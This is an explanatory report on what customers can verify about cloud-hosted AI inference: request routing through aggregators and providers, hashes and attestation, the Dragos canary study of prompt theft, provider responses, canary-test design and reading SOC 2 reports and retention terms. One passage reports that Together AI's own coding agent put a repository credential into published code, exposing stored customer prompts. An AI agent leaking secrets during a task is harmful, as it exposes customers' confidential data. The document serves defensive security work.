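# Trust and provenance of cloud-hosted AI models: what a customer can verify about infrastructure it does not run

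## What an organisation depends on when it uses a cloud-hosted model

A cloud-hosted AI model runs on machines that belong to someone other than the organisation using it. The organisation, here the customer, sends text over the internet and gets text back. It never holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the code that runs them, make up the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion such numbers, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from a security firm and the developer of the Claude models, and few organisations own hardware that could run them. So they pay an inference provider, a company that runs a model on its own or rented machines and sells access to it. (Inference is the technical word for running a trained model on an input to produce an output.)

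A customer of a cloud-hosted model receives answers and a monthly bill. Neither is reliable evidence of provenance, which means where the model, software and machine came from and what anyone did to them along the way. A customer with confidential data, or one that relies on a particular model it has tested, has to get that evidence some other way.

### One request, from the application to the GPU

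An insurer's claims software might ask a model to summarise a policyholder's letter. The software combines the letter with instructions to form a prompt, then sends it over an encrypted connection. The encryption protects the prompt only until it reaches the machine at the other end. If the insurer buys through an aggregator, a service that takes requests through one interface and passes them to many inference providers, that machine belongs to the aggregator. The aggregator decrypts the prompt, picks a provider and sends the text on over a new connection. The provider may forward it again. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of findings by the security company Dragos, reports that requests sent through aggregators often pass through more than one forwarding layer, and that every layer sees the full prompt and response.

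At the provider, the request reaches a gateway, which checks the customer's key, counts usage and chooses a machine. Encryption usually ends at or before the gateway, so whoever runs the gateway can read the request's text. Routing needs only the request's metadata, however, and *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a confidential serving system that runs on hardware anyone can buy and keeps the text encrypted past the gateway.

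The next layer is the orchestrator, software such as Kubernetes that starts, places and connects containers across many machines. It does not normally handle prompts, but its administrators can get at them by swapping one container for another or attaching a program that logs traffic. Each container starts from a container image, a packaged file system holding a program and what it needs to run. The program that matters here is the serving engine (vLLM and SGLang are two common ones), which loads the weights and answers requests. The provider controls the engine and can read prompts inside it. The provider can also read the KV cache, the intermediate results that the engine stores to avoid recomputing them. *OpenPcc* cites work showing that this cache is enough to reconstruct a prompt, so a provider that deletes a prompt but keeps the cache could still recover the prompt.

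The container usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. If the provider rents the virtual machine, a cloud company runs the hypervisor, the layer beneath it, and can inspect the virtual machine's memory from there. The same company normally owns the GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic. The GPU's memory holds the model's weights and the text being processed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even a cloud company that bars its staff from logging in to these machines typically keeps a control plane, a set of administration interfaces for shutting services down, duplicating them or changing their security settings.

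In theory, the insurer could keep the letter encrypted throughout by using homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. But one such system, THOR, generates only about 0.2 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to *OpenPcc*, so a 300-word summary would take roughly half an hour. For now, some machine has to hold the letter in readable form. The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to keep data and code hidden from the machine's operator, but most hosted models do not run in one.

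### Five ways of buying, and who secures what

Cloud companies publish "shared responsibility" guidance that divides security work between themselves and their customers. In Microsoft's description of cloud services generally, an organisation with its own datacentre owns the whole stack, and hands over more of it with each step towards finished software. For AI, Microsoft's general rule is that responsibility mostly falls on whoever performs the task. The table applies this rule to the five common ways of accessing a model.

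| Way of buying | Who runs the serving engine | Whose machines | What the customer must secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer | The developer's, or clouds it rents | Its application, access keys and users |
| A large cloud platform | The cloud company or the developer, depending on the product | Usually the cloud company's | The same, plus the platform's access and retention settings |
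| An open-weight model from an inference provider | The inference provider | The provider's, or a landlord's | Its application, keys and users, and its choice of provider |
| An aggregator or reseller | Whichever provider receives the request | Often unknown to the customer | The same, plus the rules for where requests may go |
| The customer's own deployment on rented GPUs | The customer | The cloud company's | Nearly everything above the hypervisor, weights included |

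This division establishes who must do the work, but it doesn't let the customer see whether they did it. Each row also involves unnamed parties that the customer may not expect.

Buying from the developer looks like a contract between two companies. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, dated July 2026, names the other firms that may handle customer data on its behalf. Six of them supply cloud infrastructure for the API: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cerebras. Cloudflare delivers the traffic. Contractors at TaskUs and Accenture may see samples of content that OpenAI's systems flag. Microsoft's entry alone covers 23 countries. The list tells a customer who might process a request, and it cannot say who processed any given one. Anthropic also uses several clouds. By default it may route commercial traffic to the US, Europe, Asia and Australia, and it stores data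 in the US, according to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*

On the large platforms, the company that bills the customer may not be the one that runs the model. AWS sells Claude in two forms. For its Bedrock service, AWS copies Anthropic's inference software into accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic sees neither prompts nor logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS also bills for the other product, but Anthropic operates it and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, Anthropic runs Claude even when the machines are Microsoft's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft is the data processor for the models it hosts itself as "serverless" APIs.

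Whether the provider keeps a customer's prompts and outputs also depends on the model and the customer's settings. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model for Bedrock, with exceptions for particular models. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which are among those exceptions, a customer must switch on a mode that lets AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have its staff review them, unless AWS and Anthropic have approved an exemption, according to AWS's *Data retention*. A customer that has chosen zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing, gets an error instead of an answer.

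Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Many inference providers sell access to the same model and compete on price and speed. The developer, which knows best how the model should behave, isn't involved in running these services. The customer sees only a model name, but the provider chooses the serving engine and hardware and may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change the answers.

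With an aggregator, the customer may not know the provider either. OpenRouter, the best-known aggregator, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). OpenRouter itself also screens requests in flight for child sexual abuse material, including zero data retention (ZDR) traffic, samples a small number of prompts to sort them by subject, and stores metadata on every request. Its ZDR setting controls which providers may receive a request, but its documentation warns that the setting does not cover plugins such as web search. An intermediary may also know little about its own suppliers. Tangle, a smaller gateway, relies on its operators to report which provider they use. It cannot check these reports, so it excludes the operators from ZDR routing (Tangle, *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*).

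A customer that rents GPUs and runs an open-weight model on them no longer depends on an inference provider, but it still depends on the cloud company's hypervisor and control plane. It also takes over the provider's work. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* says this includes securing the weights and the API wrapper around them, and preventing tampering with the model during deployment. Many operators do this worse than a commercial provider would. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (network addresses offering a model) exposed on the internet, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. A VPN company has an interest in alarming numbers, and some of those endpoints may have had other protection. Still, a customer that leaves a hosted service to protect its privacy can easily weaken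 it.

### Five questions

Whichever way it buys, the customer wants to know the same things:

1. Which model is running? The worry is model substitution, answering with a model, or a version of it, other than the one the provider promised.
2. On what code? The serving engine and everything around it decide what happens to a prompt besides inference.
3. On whose machines, and where? This determines which companies' staff, and which countries' courts, can reach the data.
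4. Who can read the data while the provider processes it?
5. Does anyone keep it afterwards?

A provider can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. It may run the right model and still log every prompt, and a provider that stores nothing may be serving a cheaper model without telling customers. Customers therefore need evidence that addresses the specific question they are asking. Much of the strongest evidence relies on three cryptographic techniques.

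### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A customer that knows the correct hash of a hundred-gigabyte weights file can therefore check its own copy by hashing it and comparing 64 characters.

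A matching hash shows that two files are identical but not who made them. To show who made a file, its maker can sign it digitally. The maker generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other, then uses the private key to compute a signature over the file's hash. Forging a signature requires the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if even one byte of the file has changed.

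The customer still has to know that the public key belongs to the maker. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain name. Another certificate may do the same for the signer's own key, and so on up to a root key that the customer already trusts. If an imaginary developer, Northlake, publishes a model, the customer hashes the downloaded file and checks Northlake's signature on that hash. It then checks the certificate that an authority signed for Northlake's key, and finally the certificate for the authority's key, which was signed with the root key. The root key came with the customer's operating system, so the customer is relying on a software company's decision about whom to trust.

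If every step succeeds, someone holding Northlake's private key signed exactly these bytes. The model may still be bad, and a provider that holds the same validly signed file may be using a different one to answer requests.

### Four kinds of evidence

A customer relies mostly on promises made in contract terms, privacy policies and documentation. For example, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing them. The description above of which company can enter which account also rests on the companies' own statements. A promise can address all five questions, and a contractual one gives the customer someone to sue. It can mislead because the provider lies or, perhaps more often, because the provider is wrong about its own systems, a subcontractor does something else, or an exception appears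 later in the document. A promise also doesn't stop an intruder. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos planted unique fake secrets in two million prompts and found three breached providers, as well as zero data retention (ZDR) settings that had no effect.

An outside auditor can inspect parts of a provider's systems that no customer can, so a customer can rely on the auditor's report instead of the provider's word. AWS, for instance, says it designed the Nitro System beneath its virtual machines to shut out its own operators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can find such a restriction hard to verify, but that a third party verified this one. Even an honest auditor's report can mislead. The auditor may have examined documents when it should have examined machines, or a service other than the one the customer uses, and the provider may have changed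 the system a week after the audit. The provider also usually pays for the audit and has a say in what it covers.

The customer can also run its own tests without asking permission. It can plant a canary, a unique fake secret whose later use shows that someone read the prompt, or compare a provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. These tests can miss problems if the provider recognises the test traffic and treats it better than the rest. They can also raise false alarms, since honest providers with different GPUs may give slightly different answers, which a careless test will flag as substitution. An unused canary is particularly weak evidence that nobody read the prompt, because a thief may copy it and never use it.

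Last, there are cryptographic and hardware-signed statements, which can be reliable even if the provider wants to deceive. The important one for hosted models is remote attestation, in which hardware signs a record of the software it loaded in a TEE. It fails if someone extracts the signing key or if the hardware records the wrong software, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic rely on the service provider to guarantee against both. A genuine statement can also mislead. It contains a measurement, which is a hash (or chain of hashes) of the software and configuration loaded at the start, and a hash does not reveal whether the software logs prompts. To check that, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash. Among the industrial designs that *OpenPcc* compares with its own, Apple publishes its serving images but only part of the source, while Google and Anthropic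 publish neither. Apple also makes the chips that sign the statements about its own service, so a customer who doubts Apple has no independent source to check with.

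## Tracing who handles a request and whether they keep it

A customer can learn a good deal from documents and settings it already has before it runs any tests. It needs to find out which companies receive its prompts and whether any of them keep the text. The contract usually names one company, but a request may pass through several.

### Drawing up the list of companies

A customer should start with the company that bills it. Many providers, including OpenAI, publish a list of their subprocessors. For each firm listed, the customer should note what it does, in which countries, and when it sees readable text. The customer should also keep a dated copy of the list, because providers revise it. Subprocessors may have subprocessors of their own, whose lists the customer should read too.

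These lists don't always show who runs the model. The customer should ask the seller in writing whether it runs the serving engine itself, and whether it ever forwards requests to another company's API, including when its own machines are full or broken. A seller that says in good faith that it hosts the model itself can still be wrong about some requests. Novita, an inference provider, disclosed in November 2026 that a routing error had sent some customers' requests to the API of MiniMax, the Chinese company that developed the model.

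If a model's weights are unpublished, normally only its developer and the developer's cloud partners can run it, so any other seller must be forwarding requests to one of them. A very low price is a warning that the seller may have obtained its access illegitimately. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, reports that the identity company Okta found access to AI models on sale at discounts of 70 to 90%. The sellers used stolen session tokens and API keys, or promotional credits collected through fake accounts. Okta observed almost 900 active users of one such service, "Poison Claude". These users' prompts run under somebody else's account, so they have no claim to any privacy terms the account holder agreed to. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that China's Ministry of State Security gave developers a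 similar warning about grey-market relay services.

A customer that buys through an aggregator has to change some settings to limit which providers can keep its data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) lists the settings for OpenRouter's API. Setting `provider.zdr` to true restricts a request to endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR). Changing `provider.data_collection` from its default, `allow`, to `deny` excludes providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them.

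These filters still leave the choice of provider to the aggregator. Rašić argues that OpenRouter customers have to decide for themselves which providers to trust and then pin them, meaning that only those providers may receive a request. The customer should also switch off automatic fallback, or the aggregator may send the request elsewhere when the pinned provider is down. Pinning makes the service somewhat less reliable and perhaps more expensive, but it leaves the customer with two or three companies to investigate instead of more than 80.

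A pin controls only the next step of the route. The pinned provider may forward requests, and the aggregator may receive them through another service. OpenRouter announced that it powers inference on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, six days before it published *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), its statement on the breaches described below. A company that signed up with Hugging Face might not think to check OpenRouter's suppliers.

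Aggregators commonly report which provider answered, either in the response or in an activity log. The customer should store that name with the time, the request's ID and the privacy settings. If a provider later announces a breach between two dates, the customer can work out which prompts it sent to that provider in that period. The name shows only where the aggregator says it sent the request, but the token count gives a rough check on what happened next. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) mentions a seller that silently added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. Formatting always adds a few tokens, but a customer that counts its own tokens would notice 1,000 extra, unless the seller also falsified the count.

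A request's route can also be tested directly. The security company Dragos built "something like traceroute for AI inference", referring to the network tool that lists the machines a message passes through. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes two techniques. Dragos put the address of an image on its own server into each request, so that any system fetching the image revealed its network address and the time. It also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wrapped the error message it got from the next one, and the nested messages exposed the chain. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos could not identify, though some of these systems may be ordinary servers belonging to a known provider. The techniques would miss a company that forwards text without fetching the image and cleans up its error messages.

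The customer can put the results in a short table, like this one for an imaginary insurer that uses an aggregator and has pinned one provider.

| Company | How the insurer knows about it | Who has its promise not to store prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator | Contract and invoice | The insurer |
| Pinned provider | Routing settings and response metadata | The aggregator |
| Model developer, used as overflow | The provider's written answer | Possibly nobody |
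| Cloud company that owns the GPUs | The provider's subprocessor list | The provider |
| Unidentified server | Image fetch | Nobody |

### What a privacy flag does

Encryption protects a prompt only between one company and the next, so every company that passes it along can usually read it. An aggregator may need the text to convert the request to another provider's format, count tokens or screen for abuse. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post, quotes HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, as saying that "every hop can see the entire prompt and response". The exceptions are services that keep the prompt encrypted until it reaches a trusted execution environment (TEE).

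When a request includes a ZDR flag, the aggregator sends it to an endpoint whose provider has promised not to store prompts. The provider may never see the flag. It is bound by its agreement with the aggregator, to which the customer is usually not a party. The wording of these agreements, which often contain exceptions, is a matter for the contract review. If the provider forwards the prompt, the next company may not have agreed to anything. Even if a provider means to keep its promise, another of its systems, such as a security log, may store part of the prompt, and no agreement binds a thief who obtains it.

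### The Dragos canary study

Moore found all of these failures in a study published on 19 November 2026. His team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Press accounts agree on the figure, although *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) puts it at slightly under two million.

The prompts carried canaries, or fake secrets. Each was an AWS access key, a password for logging in to a server over SSH, a unique URL, or a reference to a private code repository (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). The AWS keys were real but belonged to empty accounts with full logging. Each secret went into only one prompt, sent to one provider, and Dragos controlled the systems where it could be used. When someone used a secret, Dragos could look up the prompt, the model, the router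 and the privacy setting. If several companies had handled the prompt, a single use could not show which one leaked the secret. To find out, Dragos would have to compare secrets sent by different routes.

The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from at least three hosting providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, thieves took about 200 AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. They took every request from those windows. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the thieves were copying only at those times or Dragos was sending keys only then. If the latter, the theft could have gone on for much longer.

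Some of those keys had been in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic as it reached the provider, though KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, a setting that governs what the provider stores afterwards could not have protected the requests. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside, and some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried the ZDR flag.

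The thieves tried some keys within hours. They listed storage, searched for further credentials and tried to create accounts that would let them back in later, making tens of thousands of AWS calls. Faisal reports that one key Dragos planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later. Secrets from two of the breached providers turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker had probably compromised both. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed those requests alongside the bait.

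Some sellers on one inference marketplace read prompts without breaking in anywhere. The marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller, so they offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and waited. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. The Hacker News describes one in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them, then tried several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer. One of those keys had been sent through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. A stranger could therefore have read the prompts of a customer who avoided marketplaces. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped the forwarding.

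Dragos also reported that, from July to October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted URLs in over half the prompts that the researchers sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so there is no sign that the flags helped. The flagged requests may have taken different routes, so the figures don't show that the flags made things worse. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to US hosting companies that resell the lab's models. Dragos's study did not name the lab, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) attributes the identification to Dragos.

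One planted link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had shown the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and so inferred that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt, though a stored copy of the link alone would have been enough.

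Fetching a URL is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than trying a stolen key. Software fetches links for many reasons, and some AI services do it to answer the question. But a fetch long after the answer means somebody kept the link. One large US provider was still requesting a planted URL more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search endpoint, so the practice isn't limited to small or foreign companies.

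### How the companies responded

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It said the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself and that it had notified every customer who might be affected. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties. Endpoints that lost ZDR status must pass validation to regain it. These measures are sensible, but they also show that OpenRouter had been granting ZDR status without such tests. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, and neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached.

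*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the most detailed of the notices, published by Together AI, a US inference provider. For testing, Together had collected samples of customers' prompts to three models, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private repository. An AI coding agent then included a credential for that repository in code that Together published. Someone used the credential to download the samples before Together's scanner caught the mistake. That person searched the samples for other credentials and tested the ones they found, five of which were Dragos canaries. The dates are close to those of Dragos's earliest breach, although Dragos has not said that Together was one of its three.

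An intruder could take those prompts only because Together had stored them. ZDR would have prevented this leak, provided it also covered test samples, but it would not have stopped a thief from copying traffic as it arrived. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts, moved towards short-lived credentials, begun checking all proposed code changes for secrets and tightened its rules for coding agents.

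MiniMax confirmed part of what Dragos had found. In a notice of 24 November, it said a security monitoring system had extracted URLs from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said the system recorded only URLs and IP addresses, and that it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties. It has deleted the URLs and disabled the system on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

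This account would explain most of the fetching, and perhaps the link on Feishu. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the request, a delay this account would also explain. But it isn't very reassuring, because a link to a shared document may be the most confidential thing in a prompt, since anyone who has it can open the document. OpenRouter was less confident than MiniMax about the rest of the text, and emailed users to warn that third parties might have read prompts and outputs sent to MiniMax models.

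Novita's notice shows how such requests could reach MiniMax from customers who had chosen another company. *Dragos: Prompts bei KI-Anbietern abgegriffen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Novita warned that third parties may have read or stored the misrouted prompts, but gave no dates. Another provider, StreamLake, blamed a scheduling error for a similar problem at two MiniMax endpoints before 22 October. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. Phala, which sells inference in TEEs, reported a compromised server.

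### How common are leaks?

The study can't show how often a typical customer would encounter a breach. Dragos chose which services and routes to test, and its mix of prompts differed from a typical customer's. The press accounts don't include the total number of providers tested, so nobody can calculate a rate from the three breaches. The results' relevance may be especially limited for a customer that buys directly from a large developer, since much of the trouble arose at resellers, marketplaces and smaller hosts.

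The number of leaks could be higher than the study suggests, because Dragos could detect a reader only if that person or program used a secret. Someone stealing source code or business plans would have no reason to try an AWS key, and an employee browsing stored prompts might never click a link. Dragos sells security products, which gives it a reason to emphasise danger. But Together and MiniMax have each confirmed part of its findings, so the study is good evidence that these things happen.

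Dragos advises customers to run a model on their own hardware if they can afford it, and otherwise to buy from the company that developed it. Customers who need a router should choose the providers behind it, check that the privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, according to anoni.net, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work. Removing passwords, keys and private links from prompts costs much less and limits the damage from any leak.

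### Running a canary test

A customer can run a small version of the Dragos test on its own routes, but the fake credentials must not give access to anything. ai.rud.is (2026) describes an AWS role whose policy denies every action, so each attempt fails and leaves a log entry. AWS denied all 25 calls that two operators made with the stolen credentials, and the log showed that they had been trying to run AI models at someone else's expense.

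The customer should plant both a URL and a credential. A URL detects more kinds of reading because automated scanners open URLs, but an attempt to use the credential is much stronger evidence of bad intent. The customer should put each secret in only one request and record the time, provider, model and settings. The requests should use the same account as real traffic and resemble it in length and subject, or the provider may treat them differently.

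False alarms are most likely to come from the customer's own systems. Its logs and monitoring tools may hold the same prompts, and an office chat program may open a link to show a preview. To check, the customer can put a few secrets in its logs that it never sends to a provider. If one of those sets off an alarm, the leak is in its own systems. When the customer reports a real alarm, it should follow Dragos and reveal only part of the secret, so that it can recognise later use by someone with the full text. It should also keep watching for several months, because some of Dragos's links took a long time to set off an alarm.

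How many canaries does it need? Suppose a thief copies a random fraction *p* of requests and uses every secret in them. The chance that one canary escapes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* canaries all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection, this must be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. If the thief tries only one in ten of the secrets he copies, the customer needs about ten times as many.

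| Share of requests copied | Canaries needed if the thief uses every secret | Canaries needed if he uses one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,956 |

These numbers apply to each route separately. A thousand canaries sent to one provider reveal nothing about another.

The formula also assumes that the thief picks requests at random, which he may not. Suppose he copies everything during one two-hour period in a 30-day month, or 0.28% of the month, and nothing otherwise. If the customer sends 3,000 canaries within one minute, the thief copies either all of them or none, and the chance that he copies them is only about 0.28%, even though the formula would suggest that 3,000 is more than enough. Sending one canary an hour, 720 over the month, guarantees that he copies at least one. The customer can still vary the minute within each hour to make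 the pattern harder to spot, because any two-hour period contains at least one complete clock hour.

Sending hourly canaries over five routes takes 3,600 requests a month. At 500 tokens each and an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens, that costs under two dollars. The staff time needed to create the credentials and respond to alarms will cost more.

If 299 canaries produce no alarm, the customer has fairly good evidence against a thief who copies at least 1% of requests at random and tries every secret. The customer has much less evidence against a thief who looks only for source code or waits before using what he stole. It also learns almost nothing about retention, because a provider could store every prompt for years without setting off an alarm, as long as nobody opened a link or tried a key.

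Suppose the customer initially sees a 10% chance that its provider is leaking prompts, and its canaries would catch half of all leaks. After a month without an alarm, the chance is still about 5%. If the canaries would catch only one leak in ten, it is about 9%. The customer can't measure that catch rate, because it depends on what unknown people do with the text they copy.

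## Reading the provider's audits, certificates and contract

Audits and contracts can address retention, which canaries mostly can't detect. An auditor can ask to see what the provider stores, and a contract can forbid the provider to keep prompts. Most providers will share an audit report with a customer that signs a confidentiality agreement, and a competent reader can get through it in an afternoon. But similar-looking badges on a provider's security page can represent anything from months of testing by outsiders to a questionnaire that the provider filled in itself.

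### What each document examines

SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm, written to standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm compares the provider's controls, meaning its security rules and routines, with published criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. In a Type I report, the firm judges whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type II report, it also tests, mostly by checking samples, whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

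An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that the provider has a management system for finding security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to how an organisation develops and uses AI. For both, an outside certification body visits every year and renews the certificate every three years. Its auditors sample records, but the certificate the customer gets contains no test results. The useful parts are the certificate's scope line and, for ISO/IEC 27001, the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the provider chose.

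CSA STAR is a public register run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. At Level 1, the provider fills in a questionnaire about itself. Level 2 requires an outside assessment, usually combined with a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. An outside assessor tests the controls, and the provider must then keep reporting on vulnerabilities and fixes. The approval covers a defined set of systems, which may be a separate government version of the product.

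| Document | Who signs it | How they check controls | What it shows about the model or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Accounting firm | Design only, on one date | How the provider says it approves changes |
| SOC 2 Type II | Accounting firm | Samples over a period | Whether sampled changes had approval |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | Management system, with yearly visits | That a process for changes exists |
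| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | AI management system, with yearly visits | That the provider keeps records on its AI systems |
| CSA STAR | The provider (Level 1) or an outside assessor (Level 2) | Questionnaire or audit | Answers about how it controls changes |
| FedRAMP | Outside assessor, then a government official | Full assessment, then continuous reporting | An inventory of software, not tied to any request |

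None of these normally shows which model answers at a given endpoint. A SOC 2 auditor might pick 25 software changes and check that a second engineer approved each one, but would not usually hash the running program and compare it with the approved source code. Processing integrity comes closest, since it covers whether a system does what it should, completely and accurately. An auditor could use it to test whether each advertised model name leads to the right weights, but this category is optional and many reports omit it.

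The auditor also depends on the provider for evidence. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on several scales and using the lowest grade as the overall result. The scheme is for audits of AI agents, but two of its scales apply here. A separate firm paid by the company it audits gets a 2 for independence. Logs that the provider controls get only a 1 as evidence, because the provider could have altered them. By that measure, a typical SOC 2 report protects customers reasonably well against carelessness but poorly against fraud.

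### Reading a SOC 2 Type II report

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples wants to summarise letters overnight using the batch API of Calder, an invented inference provider. (A batch API accepts a file of many requests and returns the answers later, usually at a discount.) On 1 December 2026, Calder sends the insurer its latest SOC 2 Type II report, which covers security and confidentiality from 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026. The auditor signed it on 15 May 2026 with an unqualified opinion, meaning the auditor found Calder's description of its system fair and its controls effective overall. The auditor would have given a qualified opinion if a problem had been serious enough to undermine part of that conclusion.

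The insurer should next read the system description, which describes what the auditor examined. Calder's lists its real-time API and its dedicated servers in two US datacentres, but not its batch API, because Calder launched that in June. So the report contains no evidence about the one service the insurer wants to buy, although it offers some evidence of how carefully the company works.

The audit period ended 245 days before the insurer opened the file. Calder offers a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important changed up to 30 June, but providers write these letters themselves and the auditor doesn't check them. Neither the report nor the letter covers the five months since then. If Calder is audited every six months, a report for April to September should be nearly ready. The insurer should ask for it and ask whether it includes the batch API.

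The test results list two exceptions, which are cases where a control failed:

| Control | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second engineer approves each change to production | 25 of 1,840 changes | 2 had no approval |
| Staff who leave lose access within one day | 12 of 31 leavers | 1 kept access for 19 days |

An unqualified opinion is compatible with both. Two of the 25 sampled changes went in without approval. If the sample was random, the best estimate is that 8% of all changes did, or about 150, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. Even a clean result would have been weak evidence, because if one change in twenty skipped approval, a sample of 25 would miss the problem about 28% of the time. The insurer should ask what the two unapproved changes did. Calder says in its written response, printed at the back of the report, that it has retrained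 its engineers, but the auditor expresses no opinion on that.

Calder rents its GPUs from a hosting company. Its audit report uses the carve-out method, which means the auditor excluded the host's controls. The report lists the controls Calder assumes the host has, such as limits on who can administer the hypervisor. Under the inclusive method, the auditor would have tested the host's controls too. The insurer therefore needs the host's own report, and must check that it covers the right datacentres and the same months as Calder's.

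Finally, the report lists controls that customers must operate themselves. Calder's auditor assumed that customers replace their access keys regularly, delete uploaded files and switch on ZDR in their account settings. A customer that skips this list may think it has protections it never turned on.

### Contract terms that bear on infrastructure

A promise on a provider's website may not be part of the contract. Fireworks AI, an inference provider for open-weight models, states in its privacy notice that the notice "is not a contract and does not create any legal obligations", according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The customer should get the terms it cares about written into the signed agreement, or at least have the agreement refer to a dated copy of the page.

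Zero data retention (ZDR) terms need the closest reading because each provider defines ZDR differently. Fireworks AI applies it by default to open models (*Zero data retention*, Fireworks AI), OpenAI grants it only to customers it has approved, and Mistral AI limits it to certain endpoints (*Zero data retention*, Mistral AI). The exception described earlier for Anthropic's most capable models on AWS has also applied on Google's and Microsoft's platforms since June 2026.

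| Provider | When ZDR applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After approval | Batches, files, fine-tuning and stored conversations; images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic | In workspaces set up for it | The most capable models, unless exempted |
| Fireworks AI | By default, for open models | The Batch and Responses APIs; logging the customer opts into |
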